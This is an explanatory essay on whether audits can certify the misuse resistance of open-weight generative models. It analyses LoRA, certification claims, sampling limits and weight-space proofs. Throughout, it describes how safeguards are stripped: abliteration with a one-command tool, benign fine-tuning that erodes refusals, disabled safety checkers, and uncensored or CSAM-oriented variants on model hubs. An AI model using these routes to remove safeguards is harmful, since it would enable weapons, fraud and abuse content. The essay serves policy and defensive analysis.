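# Can third-party audits certify the misuse resistance of open-weight generative models?

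## What an audit of an open-weight model would have to certify

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change. The parameters, or weights, are numbers (billions of them in a large model) that the developer adjusts during training until the model gives good output. Someone who has the weights and the code to run them no longer depends on the developer. The developer may still keep the training data and its own test results private; the Centre for Future Generations' *Can open-weight models ever be safe* describes such models as not fully open-source.

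A closed-weight model stays on the developer's servers, and users send it requests over the internet. The difference from an open-weight model matters most when something goes wrong. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. OpenAI restored the previous version of GPT-4o after outside testers found that an April 2025 update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month when the paper appeared.

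Companies that build on open-weight models, platforms that host them and governments all have reason to ask about a model's misuse resistance, meaning how far it withholds harmful help or content from someone trying to obtain it. Because the developer has a stake in the answer, the natural proposal is for an independent auditor to test and certify the model. But the auditor tests one file, and any later harm may come from a modified version that someone else made.

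### How a stranger makes a new model from a released one

Two kinds of generative model matter here. A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. A diffusion image model starts from random noise and removes a little at each step until a picture remains. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021), the paper behind the open-weight image model Stable Diffusion, greatly reduced the computation needed by running this process on a compressed representation of the image. It also added layers that let a text prompt steer the result.

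Both are mostly large stacks of matrices, and users customise both in the same way, by fine-tuning: they continue the training on a smaller set of examples of their own choosing. In full fine-tuning every weight can move, so the result is a second file as large as the first. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced a much cheaper method. They leave each original weight matrix W₀ as it is and train only a correction to it, ΔW, which they build from two thin matrices:

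W = W₀ + ΔW, where ΔW = BA

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank r is a small number that the user picks. For example, a 4096 by 4096 matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 16, B and A together hold 4096 × 16 + 16 × 4096 = 131,072, which is 128 times fewer. BA can only express fairly simple changes to W₀, but Hu and colleagues found that in GPT-3 a rank of one or two could be enough for matrices whose full rank was 12,288.

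The file that holds these thin matrices is called an adapter, or often just "a LoRA". For GPT-3, the method cut the storage needed for each customised version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred versions therefore take about 354 gigabytes, including one copy of the base model, instead of the 35 terabytes needed for full copies. A user can load an adapter alongside the base model and swap it for another, or add BA to W₀ once and save the sum. The merged model has the same shape as the original and runs at the same speed.

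A variant of a released model is any model made by changing, adding to or merging the released weights. Variants are cheap to make and easy to share, and the hosting platform Hugging Face already has thousands whose safeguards were deliberately removed.

### Safeguards inside and outside the weights

A safeguard is anything meant to stop a model from giving harmful help or content. Auditors mainly need to know where a safeguard is located.

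Some safeguards are in the weights. Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, and anyone who downloads the weights gets a model with that training. For image models, *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023) presents a method for changing the weights so that the model stops producing a chosen concept, such as nudity.

Other safeguards are separate programs that run alongside the model, such as filters that check the prompt or the output. *DiffGuard* (2024) describes Stable Diffusion's safety checker as examining each image after the model generates it. Users have to fool such a filter to get past it on a company's server, but they can choose not to run it on their own machine. Casper and colleagues call external filters trivial to disable, and the bibliography of *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* lists a tutorial from August 2022 whose title gives the time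 required as five seconds.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* makes the same division, between "model-based" and "scaffolding-based" defences. It says the latter still protect against accidents and unsophisticated misusers, and that companies can build them into their own products. That seems right, but it makes the filter part of the product rather than the model. If an auditor credits the filter's protection to the model, the certification covers a safeguard that the next user can leave out.

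Safeguards in the weights are harder to remove than separate components, because the user has to change the model itself. But people do change models, and any change to the weights or internal activations that weakens the safeguards counts as tampering, whether deliberate or not. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that even benign fine-tuning can bring out harmful behaviour in a model that was relatively safe as released.

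### What makes a test an audit, and who may sign

The AI literature uses "evaluation", "audit" and "certification" loosely, but the differences matter here. Evaluation is the broadest term. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) applies it to any activity that measures or characterises a model, a system or the organisation that runs it. For example, sending a model 500 harmful requests and counting how many it answers is an evaluation.

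An audit also needs a criterion. ISO's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international standard vocabulary for testing and certification, defines an audit as a process of gathering information about an object and judging objectively how far it meets specified requirements. A note adds that the requirements are specified before the audit begins. So a laboratory that decides what counts as a pass only after running its tests has done an evaluation, not an audit, even if the tests were good.

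A certificate is a further step, the auditor's signed statement that a named model meets a stated criterion under stated conditions. ISO calls this an attestation, and every attestation has a scope, the range of objects it covers. For an open-weight model, nearly all the disputes are about scope. ISO cautions that an attestation gives assurance but does not by itself create a legal guarantee.

Who signs matters too. ISO distinguishes three parties:

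- The first party provides the object. A developer's own red team, which attacks the model to find its weaknesses, is first-party, and so is an outside consultant who works on the developer's behalf and under its control.
- The second party has a user's interest in the object, like a bank that tests a model before building a service on it.
- The third party is independent of the provider and has no user's interest.

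ISO uses "certification" only for a third party's attestation, and calls a manufacturer's attestation of its own product a "declaration". The point about consultants is somewhat relevant to AI, where developers often choose and contract the outside testers themselves. Even an independent third party has a financial interest in the assessment, though not in the sale, according to a presentation on conformity assessment by NIST, the US standards agency.

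### What the auditor gets to see

Most of the debate about AI audits has been about what auditors can access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sorts access into the levels below. The last column, added here, shows what happens to each level once the weights are public.

| Access | What the auditor can use | What it allows | After an open release |
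|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs | Test sets, hand-written attacks | Open to everyone |
| Grey-box | Some internals, such as the probabilities of possible outputs | Attacks that use those probabilities | Open to everyone |
| White-box | Weights, activations, gradients | Stronger automated attacks, study of the model's internals, fine-tuning | Open to everyone |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documentation, internal test results | Checks on how the developer built and tested the model | Only what the developer shares |

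*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit, because querying an AI system is easy, requires no theory of how the system works, and shows how it actually behaves. Casper and colleagues (2024) do not dispute that queries are useful, but they object that a finite number of them cannot guarantee anything without further assumptions, so a set of harmless answers does not rule out a failure on some other query. An auditor who works through a company's interface also cannot study the filters separately from the model, so a low rate of harmful answers may be due to a filter that the downloaded copy lacks.

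One reason to give auditors full access to an open-weight model is that anyone who might misuse it will have the same access. The UK AI Security Institute considers full-access audits one of the two most important techniques for managing open-weight risk, because input-output tests cannot show what happens once someone modifies the model.

Many of the methods for auditing closed models therefore suit open-weight models poorly. Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels, from time-limited audits of a single system to continuous checks that could rule out deception by the company. They set open-weight models aside, partly because the framework is meant to get around access problems that open weights do not always pose. An auditor of an open-weight model can still lack information and time. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock,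 Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) treats model access, information and time as separate dimensions and combines them into access levels from AL1 (black-box, with minimal information) to AL3 (white-box, with comprehensive information). It reports that two outside evaluators had less than a week with the closed model Claude Sonnet 4.5. After an open release, an auditor can take as long as the work needs, but the developer can no longer recall the model. An audit meant to influence the release has to happen before it, when the auditor depends on the developer for everything in the table.

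### Three claims of different strength

Suppose the auditor has full access and a clear criterion. What exactly would the certificate assert?

Let h(M) be the harmful-response rate of a model M, meaning the share of requests from a stated set that it answers harmfully according to a stated judge. Let ε be the highest rate the criterion allows, M₀ the model as released, and B the attacker budget, meaning the compute, data, time and skill that the claim assumes an attacker has. The auditor might then sign any of three statements.

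1. The released-model claim: h(M₀) ≤ ε.
2. The budget claim: h(M) ≤ ε for M₀ and for every useful variant M that someone can make from it within budget B.
3. The universal claim: h(M) ≤ ε for every variant M that anyone could make, at any cost.

The universal claim implies the budget claim, which implies the released-model claim. Nothing follows in the other direction.

**The released-model claim.** Suppose an auditor sends a language model 2,000 requests for help with fraud, judges 14 of the answers harmful, and reports a rate of 0.7% against a limit of 1%. Even if nobody modifies the weights, that rate depends on who is asking and how often. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) found that sophisticated attackers get past safeguards about half the time when they have ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, a failure rate of only 6.7% per attempt would produce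 that result, since 1 − 0.933¹⁰ is about 0.5. Likewise, a model at the 1% limit would produce a harmful answer at least once in ten attempts about 10% of the time. Real attackers learn from their failures, so assuming independence probably underestimates the risk. The certificate has to state whose requests the auditor used and how many tries each one got.

Suppose a developer has changed an image model's weights so that it no longer generates graphic violence. In the budget claim, the auditor asserts that nobody with one consumer graphics card, a week and a hobbyist's skill can make a useful variant that generates graphic violence in more than 1% of attempts. "Useful" means that the variant still draws well. A variant damaged until it outputs noise has also lost its safeguards, but it helps no one.

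The closest precedent in the literature is *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024), which defines resistance relative to an attacker's training budget. The defender chooses a measure of harmfulness f and a threshold φ. A model has strong resistance if f stays at or below φ after any number of steps of harmful fine-tuning. It has weak resistance if crossing φ takes more steps than the attacker's budget allows. The paper's preferred threshold is the harmfulness of the safeguarded model before the attack, which is a demanding standard because any increase in harmfulness crosses it. The paper also requires that the defence hold against harmful examples the defender has never seen, since attackers use their own data.

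Weak resistance is the budget claim with B counted in training steps. An auditor's B would have to cover more kinds of attack, because the paper considers only supervised fine-tuning (training on example requests and answers) and leaves out direct editing of the weights and reinforcement learning. There is no agreed unit for measuring those other attacks either; Casper and colleagues list tokens, steps, compute and effort as rival measures of an attack. The attacker also chooses the actual budget later, whatever B the auditor specifies. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) concludes from its own fine-tuning attacks that resistance at one training budget is no evidence of resistance at a larger one.

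The **universal claim** is that no version of this language model will ever help anyone make a biological weapon. One variant that does, made by anyone at any time, is enough to refute it. Casper and colleagues think trained safeguards cannot support this claim, because enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo them in any model. An attacker with an unlimited budget could also overwrite every weight and train the network again from scratch, which would refute the claim without showing anything about the released model. A budget claim has the same problem if its B exceeds the cost of training an equivalent model from scratch.

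*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* suggests that one way to achieve strong resistance is to use cryptography to prevent unauthorised changes to the weights. This would probably not make the universal claim hold for open-weight models, because a model whose weights users cannot change is not open-weight in the sense used here.

ISO's vocabulary distinguishes verification, which confirms that a claim about results already obtained is true, from validation, which confirms that a claim about an intended future use is plausible. The released-model claim falls under verification. The budget and universal claims extend to variants that mostly do not exist yet, so validation could at most confirm that those claims are plausible, and even that is a stretch because misuse is not an intended use.

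A buyer or regulator who sees only the words "certified misuse-resistant" could reasonably read them as the universal claim. The published evidence, however, mostly concerns M₀. Casper and colleagues found that the technical reports for most leading open-weight models include no tampering tests. The remaining question is which of the three claims evidence can support. For anything beyond the released-model claim, the answer depends first on which variants people actually make.

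## How users turn one release into many untested models

People make variants in several ways, most of them routine.

| Route | What changes | Usual purpose | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | Potentially every weight | A new skill or subject area | Enough hardware to train the whole model |
| Adapter | A small file of corrections on top of the base model | A style, a character, a task | Much less, because the base stays frozen |
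| Stacking adapters | Several sets of corrections at once | A character in a particular style | Only the downloads |
| Merging | The weights of two or more models become one file | The strengths of each parent | Arithmetic on files, no training |
| Quantisation | Every weight, rounded to fewer bits | A model that fits on a smaller machine | Some computation, usually no training |
| Abliteration | The weights that refusal depends on | A language model that answers everything | Minutes for some models |
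| Removing an external filter | No weights | No blocked outputs | Seconds |

None of these requires an intention to cause harm. Only abliteration and filter removal target a safeguard, and people may do either because refusals or blocked images get in the way of legitimate work. Removing a filter doesn't strictly make a variant, since the weights stay the same, but it does change what the user runs. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) studied image models that their makers advertise for harmful services. Of the 1,141 full models it found, only 45 came with the standard safety checker, and eight of those included instructions for turning it off.

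### Harmless training can weaken refusals

Full fine-tuning and adapter training can both weaken a model's safeguards by accident. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) reports, citing Qi and colleagues (2023) and later work, that as few as 100 harmless examples can severely degrade a language model's safety. Screening the training data for toxic content doesn't prevent this, because the examples contain none.

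The choice of harmless training examples also affects the model's safety. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) describes an experiment by He and colleagues, who picked harmless examples that resembled harmful ones, either in the model's internal representations or in the weight changes they would cause. Training on those examples made the model less safe.

Medical variants show how hard it is to predict fine-tuning's effect on safety. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) put high-risk medical questions to Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and to versions fine-tuned on medical material. Meta's model gave unsafe answers 1.6% of the time. A variant called UltraMedical did so 61.2% of the time, and another medical fine-tune did so 4.8% of the time.

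*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), by contrast, found that UltraMedical fine-tuning consistently improved safety, and that three other medical families (Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe) became less safe. The two papers tested different tasks and may have used different UltraMedical releases, so their results don't strictly contradict each other. Still, an auditor who knew only that a variant's training data was medical could not have predicted either result.

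Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, compared Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with a more mixed group of eight other public models from the same family, using five sets of adversarial or harmful requests. The eight scored 4.9 points lower for safety on average, although one scored 6.2 points higher. The group includes the plain pretrained model, which came before the safety training and scored 17.5 points lower. Without it, the average drop is about 3.1 points.

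A coding fine-tune lost about 3 points, while an abliterated version, whose maker had set out to remove its refusals, lost only 1.9. A second group, based on Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B, showed no average drop in safety. Han and Takahashi chose well-documented models and deliberately included some unsafe ones, so these averages do not describe public fine-tunes in general. They do suggest that a variant's label does not reliably predict its behaviour.

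### Stacking, merging and compressing

Users can load several adapters at once, and each combination behaves as a separate model. *Colluding LoRA* (2026) shows that adapters that look safe individually can weaken refusals when combined, so testing them one at a time would miss the problem.

Merging combines the weights of whole models into one new file. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by the AI security firm 10a Labs, describes people taking models whose makers had deliberately removed the safeguards and merging them with others to improve abilities like reasoning. Someone who merges two models for the quality of their prose may not know that one of them descends from an abliterated model.

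Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits. A model with 8 billion parameters takes about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits, so the smaller copy may run on an ordinary laptop when the original can't. People who quantise a model usually want it to behave exactly as before. But rounding changes almost every weight slightly, and Han and Takahashi cite earlier work in which small changes to the weights broke a model's safety training. An auditor therefore can't assume that a result for the original file holds for the compressed copy, which may be the one most people run.

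### Abliteration has become easy

Abliteration goes back to a 2024 paper by Arditi and colleagues, which found that a small part of a language model's internals could determine whether it refused a request (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*). Editing that part can leave the rest of the model largely unchanged. In Han and Takahashi's comparison, the abliterated Llama lost 1.9 points of general ability, the smallest loss of the eight compared.

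According to 10a Labs, removing a model's refusals required a working knowledge of how language models are built until November 2025, when a free tool reduced the process to a single command. The Financial Times tried the tool in May 2026 with Alice, a company that tests AI models for safety. The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* reports that the Financial Times removed the refusals from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes without specialist hardware. The altered model then answered questions about poisons that the original had refused. An altered version of Google's Gemma 3 answered questions about chemical weapons and wrote code for stealing credit card details.

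Alice sells safety services and benefits if the problem looks serious, but the journalists ran the Llama test themselves. A bigger limitation is that the tests show only that the altered models answered, not that the answers were correct or more useful than what a determined person could find elsewhere.

The hardware is not much of an obstacle either. Alice's chief executive, Noam Schwartz, said a laptop costing about $400 is enough, in an NPR story published by WXXI News, *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*. The motives described in the story vary. Schwartz mentions cybersecurity research, and a counterterrorism researcher suggests that police could use altered models to simulate attacks. The tool's creator, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, objects to a few companies deciding what a model may say. The story also describes someone in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have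 used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives.

Some users never handle the weights. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* describes a company that offers altered models through a web browser and markets them to security teams. The company had not yet introduced robust identity checks, so other people could also use a variant made for defenders. An auditor can therefore infer little about a variant's likely use from its maker's intentions.

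### How many image variants there are

Nobody has a complete list of variants. For image models, the best overview is *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (Africa, Heine and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which includes a survey of 63,288 adapters on one large hosting platform. CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material. Among adapters with a known base model, 68.7% were for FLUX (a newer family of open-weight image models), 18.5% for the Stable Diffusion model SDXL and its descendants, and 4.0% for the older Stable Diffusion 1.5.

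If all of the roughly 42,700 FLUX adapters worked with the same release, users could form about 900 million different pairs, not counting combinations of three or more adapters or changes to an adapter's strength.

The survey also covered what an outsider can learn about an adapter without running it. Only 21% of adapters had a detailed training record, with settings and information about the images and captions. Another 45% recorded little more than the base model, the length of training and one trigger word, which activates the learned concept when included in a prompt. Uploaders control these records and can make them misleading, which is one reason Africa and colleagues built a detector that reads the weights instead.

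Wang and colleagues counted only image models whose descriptions advertised a harmful service. They searched eight hubs and found 23,947 entries dating from October 2022 to May 2026. About 95% were adapters. The average entry had about 8,800 downloads, and the most popular had more than 19 million.

Wang and colleagues define harmful content broadly, as anything that at least one of seven hubs prohibits or restricts. About 76% of the entries involve sex or nudity and 38% involve intellectual property, with some involving both. The largest subcategory, sexualised poses and props, has 17,499 entries, and only three of the seven hubs restrict it. Far fewer entries advertise the services that most people would find alarming, with 1,105 involving minors in sexual contexts and 935 offering the likeness of a real person.

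The study also counts versions and copies separately, so its total is hard to interpret as a number of distinct models. Hubs labelled 9,760 of the entries (40.76%) as mirrored from elsewhere, leaving 14,187 without that label. But the search could not find models that avoid telltale words, so Wang and colleagues call their total a lower bound.

The researchers classified the models by their descriptions and then generated images with a sample of 170. Another AI model rated the images for harmfulness on a scale from 1 to 5. The variants averaged 3.42 for requests in their own speciality, while the 18 base models averaged 3.07. The base models' figure appears to cover all the test requests, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that much of the harmful ability was already in the base models.

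The harmful-service models also build on a different mix of base models than the adapters in the AISI survey. Of those that disclose a base, 36% build on the Illustrious model family, 22% on early Stable Diffusion versions and 22% on the Pony family. All other bases, including FLUX, make up 21%. An auditor who tested mostly FLUX adapters because they are the most common would miss most of the models advertised for harm.

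Illustrious and Pony were derived from SDXL, so more than half of the harmful-service models with a known base are at least two modifications removed from the file that an auditor of SDXL would have tested.

### How many language models have lost their refusals

Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 abliterated models in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024, according to the NPR story on WXXI News. Stokel-Walker reports more than 6,500 for July 2026. His count covers models tagged as abliterated or uncensored, or with the name of Weidmann's tool, so comparing the two figures doesn't give a reliable growth rate from May to July.

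The most detailed count is by 10a Labs, who found 12,360 Hugging Face repositories connected with the deliberate removal of safeguards between January 2024 and early March 2026. This includes models altered by fine-tuning as well as abliterated ones:

- 3,471 original altered models
- 8,164 compressed copies of altered models
- 547 merges
- 178 datasets for removing safeguards

The exact figures may be somewhat off because a single AI model sorted the repositories into these groups and nobody checked its accuracy by hand. The count also leaves out private copies and repositories on other hosting sites.

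The new tool sped up the publication of altered models. People published about 89 original altered models a month before its release and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after. The tool accounted for a little over half of the later models.

Weidmann told the Financial Times that people had used his tool to make more than 3,500 models, which had been downloaded 13 million times. His model count looks high compared with the count by 10a Labs, which implies roughly 800 originals made with the tool by early March. His figure came two months later and may include compressed copies. Downloads are a poor measure of users, since one person or automated system can download the same model many times.

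Altered versions of popular models usually appear soon after release. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) studied ten base models and found that other people had already published versions of nine with refusals removed. Weidmann says he removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. Google told the Financial Times that it evaluates its open models rigorously before launch, and that abliteration is a known problem for all of them. Even a rigorous evaluation before launch cannot cover a version made afterwards.

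### Variants outlast audits and takedowns

GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, shows how quickly assessments can stop matching a model's variants. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published an assessment of its hacking ability on 17 September 2026. Twelve days later Anthropic, a competitor, published its own tests. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. When safeguards are that weak, abliteration, which edits a model's weights to suppress refusals, probably does more to make misuse convenient than to make it possible.

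In early October, Hugging Face took down a GLM-5.3 variant whose maker had advertised it for offensive hacking. Stokel-Walker found in November that another abliterated GLM-5.3 by the same maker was still on the site, available to anyone who accepted its conditions. The maker says this second model refuses only 7.5% of harmful requests.

Even a consistent policy on one platform would have limited reach. Civitai, a large hub for image models, tightened its content rules on 23 April 2025. The next day, many harmful-service models appeared on CivArchive, which began as a way to preserve models removed from Civitai and other hubs. Of the entries that Wang and colleagues found there for April 2025, 79% dated from that day. The new rules are the most likely explanation, though the timing doesn't prove it. The number of new harmful-service models on Civitai itself hardly fell, from 451 in April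 to 446 in May.

By the end of the study, 997 of the 8,318 harmful-service models on CivArchive (11.99%) had already been removed from Civitai. CivArchive mostly links to files stored elsewhere, many of them in Hugging Face repositories, and 62% of the repositories that Wang and colleagues traced had no description. A moderator searching Hugging Face for a banned model would often have little more than a file name to identify it by.

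Altered language models persist for much the same reason. Other accounts repackage each original about 2.4 times on average, according to 10a Labs, so removing the original leaves the copies in place. Three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies, but removing such an account may not take the models out of circulation. One of the three has disappeared from Hugging Face, along with its 936 copies, and 10a Labs report that other copies of those models are still circulating.

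Downloaded copies are even harder to reach, because they can run on private systems beyond any monitoring, as AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* notes. An auditor has no public variants to test before the release, and afterwards can find only those that somebody chose to publish. Han and Takahashi found about 2,700 published, tagged derivatives of just four small language models, and tested 12 models from two of those families.

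## What testing some variants can show about the rest

Suppose an auditor tested 12 of the 2,700 or so variants that Han and Takahashi found, and all 12 passed. To say anything about the others, the auditor must either treat the 12 as a statistical sample or use a mathematical proof that covers untested variants. Both methods can give valid results, but so far those results are much weaker than a certificate of misuse resistance would need.

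### A successful attack is only a lower bound

One harmful variant refutes the universal claim, but a thousand variants that refuse don't prove it.

The same applies to measured rates. Let w(B) be the worst case within an attacker budget B, meaning the highest harmful-response rate h(M) of any useful variant M that someone can make within that budget. The budget claim is then w(B) ≤ ε, where ε is the limit that the auditor has set. If the auditor makes n variants within the budget and measures each of them, then

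max(h(M₁), …, h(Mₙ)) ≤ w(B)

because the tested variants are among those that w(B) covers. So, leaving measurement error aside, the worst result the auditor finds is a lower bound on the worst case. If one attack produces a variant with a harmful-response rate of 40%, the worst case is at least 40%, and a better attacker might reach 90%. If the auditor's best attack reaches only 0.5%, the worst case is at least 0.5%, which leaves open whether it is below a limit of 1%. A certificate needs an upper bound, and failed attacks don't supply one.

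A defence that resists the attacks it was tested against may be much weaker against others. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) examined two defences against fine-tuning and found that simple, well-known methods raised attack success from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. Nobody had systematically tried these methods on the two defences before.

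If skilled attackers search for a long time and find nothing, that is still evidence of misuse resistance. The strength of that evidence depends on who searched, for how long and with which methods, and no formula converts these factors into a percentage.

### The rule of three

Statistics can give an upper bound on a different quantity, the share of variants that are harmful. Call this share p, and suppose the auditor draws n variants independently and at random. Each draw is clean with probability 1 − p, so all n are clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a completely clean sample would be only 5% likely:

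(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n, this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

| Clean variants tested | 95% upper limit on the harmful share | Harmful variants this allows among 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 22.1% | about 22,100 |
| 30 | 9.5% | about 9,500 |
| 300 | 0.99% | about 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | about 100 |

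An auditor who tests 300 variants and finds no harmful ones can put the upper limit on the harmful share at about 1%, which still allows about 1,000 harmful variants among 100,000. If there were more than that, the chance of finding none in a sample of 300 would be less than 5%. The limit doesn't imply that 1,000 harmful variants probably exist.

Larger samples lower the limit but can't practically bring it to zero. If exactly one of the 100,000 variants is harmful, an auditor who tests n different variants misses it with probability 1 − n/100,000. Reducing that probability to 5% takes 95,000 tests.

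The calculation also assumes that the test never passes a harmful variant. If the test catches only a share s of them, the upper limit becomes (1 − 0.05^(1/n))/s. With a test that catches half, 300 clean results give a limit of about 2%. The auditor has to estimate s from known harmful variants, and a small sample leaves that estimate uncertain too. A test that catches all of 30 harmful adapters could still miss almost 10% of such adapters.

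### Why variants are not a random sample

The rule of three is less suited to open-weight variants than to something like a batch of parachutes, where it works well. An auditor can't sample from the full set of variants, as an inspector can with parachutes, and some people are deliberately looking for a variant that fails.

There is no complete list of variants to sample from, and people who want a model for something illegal have a reason to keep it private. Many public variants are compressed copies or merges of the same few models, so testing 300 files may give auditors far fewer than 300 independent chances to find a problem.

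A bigger difficulty is that people choose their variants. If 1% of variants are harmful, a user who picks one at random has a 1% chance of getting a harmful one. A user who searches for "uncensored" has a much higher chance, and one who makes a harmful variant is unaffected by how many public variants are harmful. The auditor could weight the sample by downloads, so that the limit applies to the share of downloads that are harmful. That would be closer to actual use, but it would still average over all users, most of whom mean no harm.

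The population of variants also changes after the audit. A sample drawn in October 2025, just before the one-command abliteration tool appeared, would soon have been out of date. If the auditor drew it at random, a sample can therefore support a statement about the variants listed on a named hub on a named date. It can't support the budget claim, which also covers variants that nobody has made yet.

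### Random changes and deliberate ones

The same problem would arise if an auditor skipped the public variants and instead added random noise to the released weights many times, checking each time whether the model still refuses. Chen, Wei and colleagues (*Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, 2025) ran this test on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with about 7 billion weights. They report with 99% confidence that, at a noise level of 0.01 per weight, more than 90% of random directions leave the model's score on a set of harmful requests unchanged.

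They also used optimisation to search for the worst direction, and found that a short move along it destroyed all the abilities they measured. *AsFT* (2025) reports a similar contrast in Llama-2-7B, where safety degraded rapidly along the direction of harmful fine-tuning. Because a model has billions of weights, a random change almost never points in one of the few directions that matter, whereas fine-tuning on harmful examples is designed to move the weights in one of them.

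Researchers usually measure how far a model has moved as the square root of the sum of the squared changes in its weights. By this measure, random noise with a standard deviation of 0.003 per weight moves Qwen2.5-7B by about 251, yet Chen and colleagues found that it remained at least 90% safe on average. The pretrained model, before Alibaba trained it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, is only 26 away. Fine-tuning on harmful examples moved the weights by just 0.071 in one of their runs.

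Research so far gives little support for the idea that an auditor could certify every variant whose weights avoid a few dangerous directions. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues that harmless fine-tuning may start out at right angles to the safety-sensitive directions, but that the curvature of the training path then turns it towards them. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) found no linear subspace, in the weights or in the activations, that captured safety alone, which casts doubt on whether a separate set of safety directions exists. The two papers disagree about how a model stores its safety training, but on either account an auditor couldn't clear a variant just by checking the direction in which its weights first moved.

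### Guarantees for a neighbourhood of the weights

A proof could avoid the sampling problem by covering every variant within a certain distance of the release, including the worst one. The best-developed method is randomised smoothing. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proved a tight version of the guarantee for image classifiers, covering changes to the input image. Chen and colleagues apply the same mathematics to changes in the weights.

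The idea is to average the model's score over random noise. Let p be the average share of safe answers when Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to every weight. A small move shifts the cloud of noisy models only slightly, so most of the new cloud overlaps the old one and the average can't change much. If fine-tuning moves the weights by a distance D, in any direction, then

new average safe share ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − D/σ)

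Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The formula requires an assumption only about the distance, not about the attacker's data or training method.

That distance turns out to be tiny. For Qwen2.5-7B, Chen and colleagues use p = 0.9 and σ = 0.003. Since Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, the guarantee falls to 50% safe answers at a distance of 0.0038. They give the radius of the guaranteed region as about 0.01, where the formula promises only about 2% safe answers. Ordinary fine-tuning moves the weights much further:

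| Change to Qwen2.5-7B | Distance moved | Multiple of the 0.01 radius |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on harmful examples | 0.071 | 7 |
| Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a general instruction set, in small steps | 0.25 | 25 |
| Fine-tuning on Alpaca in larger steps | 3.14 | 314 |
| An official variant, Qwen2.5-7B-1M | 152 | 15,200 |

An appendix to the paper gives σ as 0.03, ten times larger. Even with that value, the formula would guarantee only about 14% safe answers after the harmful fine-tuning and almost none after the larger-step Alpaca run.

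A variant outside the radius may still be safe, because the guarantee has to hold for the worst direction and most fine-tuning doesn't move the model in that direction. But the formula gives no useful information about such a variant, so the auditor has to test it.

More noise would widen the radius. Guaranteeing even 50% safe answers at a distance of 0.071 would require a σ of about 0.055, or 18 times the value in the example. This model can't tolerate that much noise. In one of the paper's tests, its coding score fell from 0.88 to zero at a noise level of 0.006. However, Chen and colleagues found that larger models tolerate more, with the 32-billion-parameter version withstanding nearly twice as much as the 7-billion one. They also trained a 127-million-parameter model to tolerate noise better, but whether the method works at full scale is still unknown.

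Using this proof for a certificate raises two further problems. The formula covers the average of many noisy copies of a model, but someone who downloads the model runs one copy and has no reason to add noise. The safe share also refers to a fixed set of requests, so the proof doesn't cover requests outside it.

### Proofs that slow fine-tuning down

Another approach leaves every variant possible but makes the harmful ones take a lot of compute to train. This fits the budget claim better, since an auditor would want to certify a proven minimum amount of compute. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents such a method and proves its limits.

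Fine-tuning changes the weights in small steps, each in the direction that reduces the error most. The safe length of a step depends on curvature, which is how quickly the slope of the error changes as the weights move. If L is the maximum curvature, the standard step size is 1/L, and much longer steps can overshoot and make the model worse. Rosati and colleagues prove that enlarging the singular values of certain weight matrices (the factors by which a matrix stretches its inputs) raises the curvature.

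The paper's algorithm, SpecDef, multiplies some of these values by a large number α, often 10,000 or more, and adds layers that cancel the effect on the output. The model gives nearly the same outputs as before, but fine-tuning becomes unstable at normal step sizes. Steps small enough to be stable are too small to change the weights at the precision computers use. In the paper's tests, SpecDef stopped ordinary fine-tuning of language and image models where earlier defences had failed.

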